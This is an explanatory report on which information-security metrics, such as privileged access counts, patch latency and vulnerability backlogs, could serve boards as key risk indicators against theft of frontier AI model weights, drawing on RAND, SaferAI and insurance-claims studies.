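# Information security metrics as key risk indicators for protecting frontier model weights

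## Model weights, attackers and key risk indicators

An AI model's weights are the numerical parameters it learns in training. When a user sends the model a question, a computer uses these numbers to calculate the reply. Developers store the weights as files, which can run to terabytes for frontier models (the most capable of their time). A copy of those files is a working copy of the model. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of the systems that should hold it. Companies already take many security measurements for other purposes, but it is much less clear which of them, if any, a board could use to tell that exfiltration of its model's weights was becoming more likely.

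### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs. To run the model, they also need computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts before training). RAND put the cost of computing power below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and an attacker may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. A single stolen copy is therefore enough to use the model outside the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

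The developer also cannot undo the theft. A stolen password stops working once the company changes it, but stolen weights keep working, and whoever holds them can make more copies. Because the original files stay in place, no missing file alerts the developer to the theft. In 2024, RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the most capable, and of a second leak that arguably qualified.

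*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), compares weights with research ideas. Stolen weights give an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training method is of little use without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. But weights are easier to protect in one respect, because they are large files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, while an idea can leak in a conversation. A company can therefore count the copies of its weights, the people who can reach them and the volume of data leaving the servers, but would struggle to do the same for ideas.

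### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff from frontier AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Much of the list consists of problems that any security team deals with daily, such as outdated software, stolen passwords, or a second copy of sensitive data on a less secure machine. Other entries are espionage methods, such as bribing an employee, placing a candidate in a job, or tampering with a supplier's equipment. A few are specific to AI, for example prompts that make the developer's own machines run an attacker's code. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems.

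Strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A bribed engineer could still steal the model weights from a company that installs every software fix within a day, so no single metric can measure how well the weights are protected overall.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system should withstand attackers of that class. The examples in the last column of the table below combine RAND's definitions with methods from its list.

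| Attacker class | Rough resources for one operation | Level | Example of what the level should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | A hobbyist scanning for outdated software with a ready-made toolkit |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | A freelance hacker who has tricked an employee out of a password |
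| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with less skill but real access | SL3 | A disgruntled researcher trying to copy the weights |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state support | SL4 | A foreign intelligence agency exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker |
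| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, infrastructure built over decades | SL5 | A state combining recruited staff, altered hardware and unpublished attack methods |

An insider here is anyone whose job, contract or partnership gives them legitimate access that they could misuse. RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against each takes a similar investment, though the defensive measures only partly overlap.

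Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. SL2 is largely good industry practice applied without gaps. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions, and two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. SL5 also keeps all weights that are not in production use on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" thwart their attackers, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

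The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Part of the difficulty is a lack of public evidence. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so statistics based on publicly known incidents will undercount the attackers that SL4 and SL5 address. RAND also called it challenging, "and even controversial", to assess which real systems meet which requirements.

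### Indicators, thresholds and escalation

Risk managers in banking and other industries have long used things they can observe to track dangers they cannot observe directly. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), a guidance paper for practitioners, gives the standard definitions. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a metric that provides information on an organisation's exposure to a given risk at a particular time. It must have an explicit relationship to that risk, so that there is reason to expect the exposure to change when the metric does. A key control indicator (KCI) provides information on how far a safeguard is meeting its objectives. One of the Institute's examples is the number of network access rights that nobody has reviewed within the set period.

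The same metric can be a KCI or a KRI, depending on who uses it. For the team that grants and removes permissions, the number of accounts able to read the weights is a KCI, because a rise is evidence that the team's reviews are failing. For the executive responsible for preventing theft, it is a KRI, because an attacker could take over any of the extra accounts. The Institute also distinguishes leading indicators, which help to identify emerging trends, from lagging ones, which record events that have already happened. A purely lagging indicator is close to useless for protecting weights, because the number of thefts stays at zero until weights are stolen, and that theft cannot be undone.

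An indicator becomes a management tool once it has thresholds, which are values at which somebody must act. Suppose a developer counts the people and programs that can read its full weights every Monday. The count stays between 35 and 42 over a quiet quarter, so the company sets an amber limit at 50 and a red limit at 65. A new product team then joins the project, and the count reaches 53. Under the amber rule, the manager of the access system has one week to justify or remove each new permission, and the head of security receives a notice. If a contractor's accounts later push the count to 67, the red rule requires the company to stop granting access until the count is back under 50, and the head of security to inform the board's risk committee the same day.

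The figures are invented, but the method of setting them is commonly recommended. *Risk.net*'s *Six steps for preventive KRIs* recommends deriving thresholds from a "control period" of observation under normal conditions. That works only if normal conditions were already acceptable, because a company that has always given 400 people access will set its amber limit above 400.

Fixing the rules in advance also helps bad news reach senior management. Managers at each level have reasons to pass on good news, and Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that senior management may end up with only a small fraction of the information relevant to its decisions. A red limit with a mandatory recipient removes some of managers' discretion over what to report. Such information usually moves through a risk register, a running record of risks and responses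 that lower units pass upwards to be merged into a company-wide picture. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends this arrangement in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), but concedes that the methods for aggregating cybersecurity risks are often ad hoc.

### Indicators for frontier AI

Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, applied this vocabulary to frontier models. Their scheme begins with a risk tolerance, a level of expected harm that the developer commits not to exceed. It then pairs each KRI with a KCI, so that if the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must reach its own. The tolerance and the two thresholds constrain one another, so choosing the tolerance and the KRI threshold sets the minimum standard of control. If the developer cannot meet that standard,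 it must pause development.

The most important KRI in this scheme is the model's capability. Security against theft is the paired "containment" KCI. In their example, which they label fictional, a developer whose model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must maintain security level 3 to keep the annual chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They acknowledge that nobody can yet establish such numerical links with any confidence.

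That example uses SL3 because no finer measure is available. Campos and colleagues prefer continuous metrics for containment, and suggest RAND's security levels where developers cannot set any, provided that outside parties audit them. This is a reasonable substitute, since a level at least specifies the attacker that the defences should stop. But it gives poor warning, because a level summarises many measures as judged at the time of an audit, and can stay the same for a year while access lists grow and fixes go uninstalled. A company would still need metrics that change faster to know whether its security was getting worse.

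Companies' published commitments contain almost no such metrics. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first posted in December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues, also from SaferAI, scored twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Scores on each criterion run from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. One criterion is whether a framework describes in words the containment required at each capability threshold. On this, the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Google DeepMind and Meta 75%, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic 50%, xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere 25%, and OpenAI and Naver 10%.

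Ten of the twelve companies scored zero on quantitative containment thresholds. Anthropic received 10% and Google DeepMind 50%, largely because DeepMind cited RAND's security levels and tied them to capability thresholds. The highest-scoring "quantitative" commitment therefore used the same five-level scale that Campos and colleagues had proposed as a fallback. G42's framework illustrates the gap between the two criteria. It requires security that makes it "highly unlikely" that a malicious party could obtain the weights, which is a clear aim but doesn't specify a probability.

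Several companies scored higher for describing their safeguards than for stating how much protection would be enough. OpenAI scored 40% for its containment measures. Amazon scored highest, at 74%, for nearly three pages of detail on encryption and similar controls. Companies gave less evidence that their measures meet their thresholds, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on this.

These scores have limitations. SaferAI graded the companies against its own framework, and it had helped G42 write the document that scored highest on one criterion. The scores also predate the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. Most importantly, they cover only published promises. A company may well track dozens of security metrics internally and share them with its board without publishing any.

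### Candidate indicators and four tests

Five groups of measurements are plausible candidates for such a board.

- Privileged access is the number of people and programs with permission to read or move the weights, or to change the systems that guard them.
- Patch latency is the time from a fix becoming available, or a flaw becoming known, to the installation of the fix; the backlog of serious vulnerabilities still open is its companion.
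- Dwell time runs from an intruder's first entry to the discovery of the intrusion, and companies often report it with the time they take to detect a harmful event and the time they then take to contain it.
- Insider-risk flags are alerts about staff or contractors whose behaviour departs from the usual pattern, for example through unusually large downloads.
- Red-team results record how far a group got when the company hired or assigned it to attack the company's own systems.

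Each metric covers only part of RAND's list. Patch latency, for instance, doesn't measure exposure to zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix.

To deserve a board's attention, any of these indicators must first be shown to move before a loss. *Six steps for preventive KRIs* suggests checking after an incident what colour the relevant indicators had been. If they were green, the indicators may be irrelevant or their thresholds wrong. If they were red, the indicators may be sound, and the next step is to find out why nobody acted. Thefts of frontier weights are too rare for this check to yield much, so most of the evidence has to come from breaches of other kinds of data, at companies that may have faced less determined attackers.

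An indicator should also distinguish safe organisations from unsafe ones. If breached and unbreached companies have similar values, a board learns little from its own company's value. Comparisons between organisations can also mislead, because few have matching exposures, as the Institute of Operational Risk warns. An AI developer with average figures for a software company may still have too little protection for its model weights.

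Consistent measurement is difficult. When counting people with access to the weights, one company may include only the researchers who open the weight files, while another also includes the administrators who could grant themselves permission to do so. The second company will report a larger number, but its report will be more honest. Without a fixed definition, a trend may reflect only a change in how people are counted.

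The last test is whether the indicator stays informative once people know they are being judged by it. A security team with a target limiting the number of open serious vulnerabilities can meet it by fixing flaws or by reclassifying them as less serious, and the board sees the same total either way.

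## Insurance and scanning data: which measures went with breaches

Companies must report an attack to claim for it on their cyber insurance, so insurers and brokers have records of which companies had incidents and when. Rating firms scan the internet-facing systems of very large numbers of organisations and grade what they find. Analysts can match the two sets of records to check whether companies with poor measurements went on to have more incidents. This directly tests whether a security metric moves before a loss, although the losses are at ordinary companies.

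### Ratings from outside scans

Bitsight, one of these rating firms, gave its scores for 365,000 organisations to Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the insurance broker Marsh. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022) matched the scores to companies that had bought cyber insurance through Marsh. This left about 12,000 organisations and almost 16,000 company-years (one company observed for one year) between 2018 and 2021. An incident was any malicious attack that led to an insurance notification or claim. The yearly rate was 2.35%, or roughly 370 incidents in total. Each score dated from the start of the year, so an incident later that year could not have caused it.

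The analysts measured the association with a rank-biserial correlation, which compares every company that had an incident with every company that did not. The coefficient is the share of pairs in which the victim had the better score, minus the share in which it had the worse one. If victims scored worse in 60% of pairs and better in 40%, the coefficient is −0.2. A coefficient of −1 means every victim scored worse than every non-victim, and zero means neither group tended to score worse. The method uses only the order of the scores, so it suits grades that have no natural unit.

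Bitsight's overall rating and 13 of its components had statistically significant correlations with incidents. "Patching cadence" had the strongest correlation, followed by outdated software on desktops and laptops, devices running unwanted programs, and outdated software on phones and tablets. Patching cadence combines how many systems have important vulnerabilities with how quickly the company fixes them. The overall rating ranked only fifth because Bitsight's formula gave the most predictive components too little weight.

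A rank correlation is hard to convert into a probability of attack, so Marsh McLennan also reported relative risks. Compared with companies rated 750 or more, those rated between 650 and 700 were 1.5 times as likely to have an incident, those between 500 and 650 were 3.2 times as likely, and those below 500 were 4.8 times as likely. For the individual components, the highest relative risk associated with a poor grade was between 2 and 5. Companies whose devices made unexplained contact with other networks had one of the highest, 4.2, yet that component ranked last of the 13 by correlation. The likely reason is that few companies had the problem, and a rare problem can be a serious warning for the companies that have it but useless for ranking the others.

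Even with a relative risk of 4.8, most companies with poor ratings have no incident in a given year. If 2% of the best-rated companies have an incident in a year, just under 10% of the worst-rated do. A poor rating gives a board a reason to ask questions, but it only weakly predicts an incident.

SecurityScorecard, a rival rating firm, worked with Marsh McLennan on a similar study. *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* covers about 12,000 organisations from 2019 to 2021, with an incident rate of 3.1%. It defined incidents more broadly than the first study, to include accidents. Seven of SecurityScorecard's scores predicted incidents. The best predictor was endpoint security, which measures whether browsers and operating systems on a company's devices are up to date, followed by patching cadence. The two studies reached similar results, but both took their incidents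 from Marsh McLennan's clients in overlapping years, so the second only partially replicates the first.

### Company size

Larger companies have more incidents. In *Reduce cyber risk*, the incident rate rises from 1.6% for companies with revenue below $100 million to 7% between $100 million and $500 million, 9.3% between $500 million and $1 billion, and 9.9% above that. This sixfold difference is larger than the gap between Bitsight's best- and worst-rated companies. *The impact of cyber security management practices* (2023), a study available from Bitsight, also found that larger companies faced a higher risk.

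Company size can create a correlation between a security score and incidents even if the score has no bearing on them. A scanner is more likely to find an outdated browser at a company with 50,000 laptops than at one with 50, and the larger company also has more employees for criminals to deceive and more money to extort. A rank-biserial correlation does not adjust for company size.

Size does not seem to explain everything, however. When SecurityScorecard analyzed each revenue band separately, endpoint security was still the best predictor among companies earning $100 million to $500 million and among those earning over $1 billion. In the band between $500 million and $1 billion, which held 559 companies and about 52 incidents, the analysts could not distinguish any factor from statistical noise. The rate also differed by sector, at 6.1% in education, 4.9% in the information industry and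 2.2% in real estate.

### What insurance questionnaires add

Marsh gives its clients a self-assessment with hundreds of questions, including some about practices that an outside scan cannot reveal, such as how a company manages its administrators and whether anyone reads its security alerts. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) compares the answers with US incidents between November 2020 and November 2021. For each control, the analysts divided the incident rate among companies that answered "no" by the rate among those that answered "yes", and called this ratio the signal strength. A value of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often.

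| Control | Signal strength | Companies answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that automatically enforce secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Software that manages administrator rights on desktops | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on devices | 2.23 | 82% |
| Monitoring centre with alerts for unauthorised access | 2.19 | 88% |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
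| Test phishing emails to staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

Marsh McLennan presented the result for hardening as its main finding, but it depends on the 4% of companies that answered "no". The overall incident rate was 9.6%, which includes reports of events that caused no insured loss. Of every 1,000 companies that answered this question, about 40 lacked the control. If the overall rate applies to those 1,000, about 18 of the 40 had an incident. Six fewer incidents among the 40 would reduce the ratio from 5.58 to about 3.7. An incident rate of 45% also suggests that these companies had other problems. A company that cannot enforce settings on its own computers is probably weak in many other ways, and the study considered each control in isolation.

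The target for patching high-severity flaws had a larger signal than the target for critical flaws, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. A company that fixes high-severity flaws within a week presumably fixes critical ones at least as fast, so the question may simply identify the most thorough quarter of companies.

Companies that required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) for all administrator accounts had slightly more incidents than those that did not, with a signal strength of 0.85. The value was 0.84 for requiring it to reach the most sensitive data. Requiring it for remote logins went with somewhat fewer incidents, at 1.25, and companies that did all three had the best result, at 1.44. Marsh McLennan concluded that the control has a strong effect only when companies apply it broadly. Another possible explanation is that companies facing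 more attacks adopt it first.

Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material incident. These rehearsals include tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined attack. The effect is small. If a company without exercises has a 10% chance of an incident, one with them has an 8.7% chance. Rehearsing should limit the damage from a break-in more than it prevents one, and the announcement attributes the result to "secondary benefits", such as better security habits. An exercise programme may therefore be useful mainly as a sign that a company is well run.

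The same research found that each 25% increase in the share of laptops and workstations with endpoint detection software, which monitors a device for signs of intrusion, was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. A coverage percentage is more useful to a board than a yes-or-no answer, which would stay the same if coverage fell from 98% to 90% within a quarter.

### Agreement across 18 studies

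*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, compared these results with others. It collected 18 field studies, eleven from industry and seven academic, that each examined security measures at real organisations alongside real attacks. The studies used different definitions and statistics, so the review compared how controls ranked within each study instead of averaging their effect sizes.

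The best predictor of breaches was the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker can reach. Part of it is an unavoidable result of doing business. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security indicators raised that by only 3 percentage points. Companies can reduce the rest of their attack surface by closing unneeded connections and turning off risky services. Patching speed was the second-best predictor. According to the insurer Coalition, policyholders with even one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to file a claim.

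The evidence on other controls was weaker. Only questionnaire studies linked monitoring to fewer claims or lower costs. Privileged access management, which limits and records the use of powerful accounts, had the second-largest effect in Marsh McLennan's data but ranked only twelfth for reducing breach costs in an IBM study. No other study in the sample tested this control.

Multi-factor authentication cut compromises of individual Microsoft accounts by 99%, but it was the weakest of the eleven controls in Marsh McLennan's company-level data. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* concluded from contrasts like this that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one. This favours key risk indicators that measure upkeep, such as the time taken to install fixes, over those that list installed products.

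Most of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Bitsight and SecurityScorecard sell ratings, and Marsh sells insurance and advice on obtaining it. Bitsight's own summary, *Marsh McLennan Study* (2022), describes a comparison of 365,000 organisations, about thirty times the number that Marsh McLennan matched to insurance records. Trade coverage can exaggerate further. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reported that response planning "tops list of most effective security measures", but Marsh McLennan had ranked it fifth.

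The review's main findings are nonetheless hard to explain by self-interest. A company's own staff can fix software and close unused connections as routine work, and the industry could have made more money from studies that favoured an expensive product.

### Prediction and cause

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to predict incidents without help from the organisations concerned. They collected 258 measurements of each organisation's network from outside, including signs of poor administration, such as misconfigured mail servers, and the number of its addresses that appeared each day on public blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning. They trained a machine-learning model on earlier incidents and tested it on later ones, using more than 1,000 reports from 2013 and 2014. The model flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident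 and 10% of those that did not.

Those rates sound better than they would be in use, because incidents are rare. Suppose 10,000 companies have incidents at Marsh McLennan's rate of 2.35%. The model would correctly flag about 212 of the 235 victims, but it would also flag about 977 of the other 9,765 companies. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be about 18%. Incidents were also so rare in Liu and colleagues' data that, as they acknowledge, a model that called every organisation safe would have been more than 99% accurate.

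Their most useful result for a board is that how long an organisation's bad periods lasted, and how often they returned, contributed more to the model's predictions than how many of its addresses were on a blacklist. How quickly an organisation cleaned up was therefore a better predictor than how much trouble it had at any one moment.

None of this establishes that better security caused fewer incidents, and the simplest comparison can suggest the opposite. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2023) analysed 993 firms from a compulsory government survey of Israeli businesses that asked about 20 precautions. After adjustment for size, revenue and industry, each additional precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of having had to handle an attack in the past year. Firms buy protection after an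 attack or because they expect one, which can produce this correlation.

To separate the effect of precautions from firms' reactions to incidents, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect incidents only by changing the precautions a firm takes. Their instrument was whether the firm had fully implemented government security guidance issued in 2017, well before the year studied. The sign of the estimate then reversed, and each precaution lowered the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points. For large firms with high revenue that used e-commerce and cloud services, adopting all six basic precautions cut the estimated chance from 80% to 42%.

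The estimate is imprecise, with a p-value of 0.09 and a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the six precautions that runs from a fall of about 81 points to a rise of about 5. It also assumes that firms that followed the guidance were no more careful than others in ways the survey missed, which is doubtful. The reversal still matters for anyone reading a dashboard, because a rising count of security controls may mean that a company is safer or that it has just been attacked.

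### Thefts that never become claims

All these studies can count only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. If an intruder copied a developer's weights undetected, claims data would record no incident at that company. Good detection can also make a company look worse, because it finds more incidents to report. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report for the insurers' research body the Geneva Association, note that many attacks still go unreported. They also found that most insurers struggle to assess risk accurately, partly because they can see little of their clients' internal security.

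Most of the recorded incidents are the work of criminals who make themselves known. Ransomware and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it fails, made up close to half of the 2024 incidents that Pain and Romanosky cite. In the largest of the three incident collections that Liu and colleagues used, only 16 of roughly 700 relevant reports were cyber-espionage. They removed cases of deliberate misuse by insiders and said their method was not aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives.

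The meaning of these correlations depends on the attacker's goal. Criminals who want money can scan thousands of companies and attack the easiest, so a company with outdated software draws more than its share of attacks. A state that wants one developer's weights cannot get them from an easier target, so it will look for any weakness that developer has, including ones no scanner can detect. Controls can also be less effective against a determined attacker. In a study of Google accounts that *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* covers, one form of multi-factor authentication stopped 94% of phishing-based attacks but 76% of targeted ones.

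The studies also missed most of the measurements that matter for weights. Of the five candidate indicators, they tested only patching speed in roughly the form a board would see. On privileged access, Marsh McLennan asked about software for managing desktop administrator rights, but none of the studies counted the people who could open a company's most valuable files. The closest measure to dwell time was questions about monitoring, and the closest to red-team results was discussion exercises. None of the studies covered insider-risk flags. The meta-review calls this a "searchlight effect", in which researchers study what they can easily measure, mostly internet-facing equipment. The lack of findings about access lists is therefore not evidence that they are unimportant.

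### Ten companies, one incident

There are too few frontier AI developers to run the same study on them. Observing ten developers for four years would yield 40 company-years. At an incident rate of 2.35% a year, the ten would have 0.94 incidents in total on average, and a 39% chance of having none. It would take about 1,600 years of observing them to match the number of company-years in the Bitsight study.

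Suppose half of them had weak security and were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident as the other half, the widest gap in Bitsight's ratings. With the same average rate, we would expect about 0.8 incidents in the weak group over four years and about 0.2 in the strong group. The two most likely outcomes, no incidents or a single one in the weak group, would not be enough to show that the groups differed.

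Developers are large and attractive targets, so 2.35% may be too low. At the 9.9% that SecurityScorecard found for companies with over $1 billion in revenue, the ten developers would have about four incidents in four years. The $500 million to $1 billion band had 52 incidents, which were too few to yield a result, and the ten developers would need about 50 years to have that many. These would be ordinary insurance incidents such as ransomware, and presumably few, if any, would involve theft of weights.

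Counting lesser events would give more data. In the Israeli survey, which included attempted attacks, 46% of firms reported at least one incident within a year. At that rate, ten developers would produce about 18 cases in four years. However, only about a tenth of the firms that handled an incident said it had harmed them. Researchers could use such events to find which developers have the most incidents, but they would have to assume that those developers are also the most likely to lose their weights.

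## Measurements of patching: vulnerability backlog and patch latency

Patching speed has the best support in insurers' data of the five candidate indicators. But companies calculate it in several ways, and the result from the most common method can stay level or improve while more flaws go unfixed.

### Closed cases and open ones

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Publicly known flaws usually have a CVE number, an identifier in a shared international list. Scanners compare the software on each machine with that list and record every match, so one flaw on 500 servers can count as one vulnerability or as 500 "instances". Companies commonly report four measures:

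- the backlog, or number of critical vulnerabilities open on a given day;
- the time to fix, as a mean or median number of days;
- the share of vulnerabilities fixed within a deadline;
- asset coverage, the share of the company's machines that its scanners examine.

The first three measurements depend on the fourth, scan coverage. If scanners reach 80% of machines and the team fixes 90% of the flaws they find on time, the company can confirm on-time fixes for only 72% of its flaws, assuming the unscanned machines have as many flaws each as the scanned ones. The 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax began at an unpatched server that its scans had missed.

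The most common error is to average the time to fix over closed cases only. Dashboards usually do this because open cases have no end date. Suppose a team finds ten critical flaws on the same day, fixes eight of them on day five, and still has two open on day 90. The average on day 90 is still five days. If the team fixes the last two on day 120, the average rises to 28 days, and the board sees a worse figure just when security has improved. A manager judged by this average has an incentive to leave the two old flaws open. The median doesn't help, because it is five days with or without them.

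A survival curve plots the share of all discovered flaws that are still open after each number of days since discovery. For the ten flaws, the curve stays at 100% until day five, drops to 20%, and is still at 20% on day 90.

Recently discovered flaws can make patching look slower than it is. Suppose the team found five more flaws three days ago and has fixed none of them. A simple count would show seven of 15 flaws, or 47%, still open, though the team has hardly had time to fix the new ones. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, takes each day after discovery and counts only the flaws that the team tracked for at least that long and had not already fixed. If there are n such flaws and the team fixes d of them that day, the estimate multiplies the share still open by 1 − d/n. On day five, n is 10 and d is 8, so the curve still falls to 20%.

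Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) contains a real example of the error. Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning, analysed 1.01 billion records for Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). Each record is one flaw on one machine, and every flaw is on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have already used.

| Measure | Nov 2023 – Oct 2024 | Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 |
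|---|---|---|
| Median days from detection to fix, closed cases | 9 | 9 |
| Mean days from detection to fix, closed cases | 32.0 | 23.6 |
| Still open 7 days after listing | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Still open 28 days after listing | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Still open 364 days after listing | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Instances in total | 296 million | 527 million |

A board that saw only the first two rows would conclude that patching was steady or getting faster, and would miss that a larger share of flaws was open at every later point. Qualys argues that teams kept up their speed but had far more to fix. The steady median does not establish that they were as fast as before, because it leaves out every flaw that nobody fixed. More than half of the rise in the open share at day seven was already present when the government listed the flaws, because organisations had fixed only 12.1% of instances by then, down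 from 16.6%. Qualys proposes automated patching, which it sells.

Other large datasets give very different figures. According to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days, and organisations fixed only 26% of the listed flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that the rating agency Moody's put the median for known exploited flaws at 87 days. Qualys's figures are nine days and 91% of flaws fixed. Part of the gap may come from how each source counts a fix. An organisation that patches a flaw on 91 of its 100 machines scores 91% if analysts count instances, but zero if they count only flaws removed everywhere. A company therefore learns little from comparing its median with a published one.

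### Severity, likelihood and known exploitation

Three public sources help security teams decide which flaws to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, with "critical" starting at 9. The base score reflects how an attacker would reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what permissions it needs and how much damage it could do. It does not reflect whether anyone is using the flaw or whether the affected machine holds model weights. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days, based on patterns in earlier attacks. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, set it up in 2021 under *BOD 22-01*, an order to federal agencies.

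VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks attacks, found evidence that attackers had used just 1% of vulnerabilities in 2025. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, confirmed exploitation of only 146 newly disclosed vulnerabilities with a CVSS score of 7 or more that year, though this was twice as many as in 2024. A raw count of critical vulnerabilities therefore consists mostly of flaws that nobody will attack. A team could reduce that count from 400 to 300 without fixing the one flaw that criminals are using against the company's remote-access server.

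This is consistent with the insurance studies, in which companies with unresolved critical flaws had more claims. A long backlog is a sign of poor upkeep in general, so it helps an insurer rank thousands of clients. It is less useful for a single company that wants to know whether its risk rose this month.

In June 2026, CISA stopped using severity as its main criterion for ranking flaws. Its new directive ranks them by whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and how much control they would gain (CISA, 2026). These four criteria produce 16 combinations, each with its own deadline (Tenable, 2026). The most dangerous require action within three days, while some of the least dangerous can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. A board could ask for its backlog sorted by the same criteria, plus whether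 the machine has any route to the weights.

The KEV catalogue is also incomplete. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 newly exploited vulnerabilities against decoy machines with real flaws run by VulnCheck. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that CISA had added only 12 of them to its catalogue. EPSS is limited for an AI developer because it forecasts attacks across the whole internet, and a spy agency seeking one company's weights may use a flaw that no one else exploits.

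### How soon attackers arrive

Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of the breaches in the 2026 DBIR. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that exploited vulnerabilities overtook stolen credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Estimates of how much time a company has to install a fix vary with the statistic used.

Google's threat analysts measure the mean time to exploit, which runs from a patch's release to the first known attack. Their figures appear in the annual report of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative value means that, on average, attacks began before the patch was released. The 2024 figure is based on 112 exploited flaws. VulnCheck's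 sample for the first half of 2026 has 495 exploited flaws, with a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation, down from 120 in 2025.

These figures are compatible. They use different samples and starting points, and one is a mean while the other is a median. A few very early attacks can pull a mean below zero. If attackers first use nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean is −7 days, yet a team that patches within a week would fix nine of the ten before attackers use them. Qualys cites a real case in which attackers used a Windows flaw 182 days before its disclosure.

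The distribution is more useful for setting a deadline. In VulnCheck's data, attackers had used 23% of the 495 flaws by the day of publication and another 15% within the next 31 days. A company that fixed every flaw within a month would therefore have done so before the first known attack in about 61% of cases. For 11% of the flaws, the first evidence of exploitation came more than four years after publication, so old unpatched flaws, which an average of closed cases leaves out, are still worth fixing.

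### What AI did to deadlines in 2026

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was. A skilled person can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out the flaw and write an exploit (code that makes use of it), but this used to take days or weeks. In November, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reported that Google had found an AI framework that did this with no human involved. Attackers may not even need a patch: *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) relays the account of a developer whose own AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, before the public had a fix.

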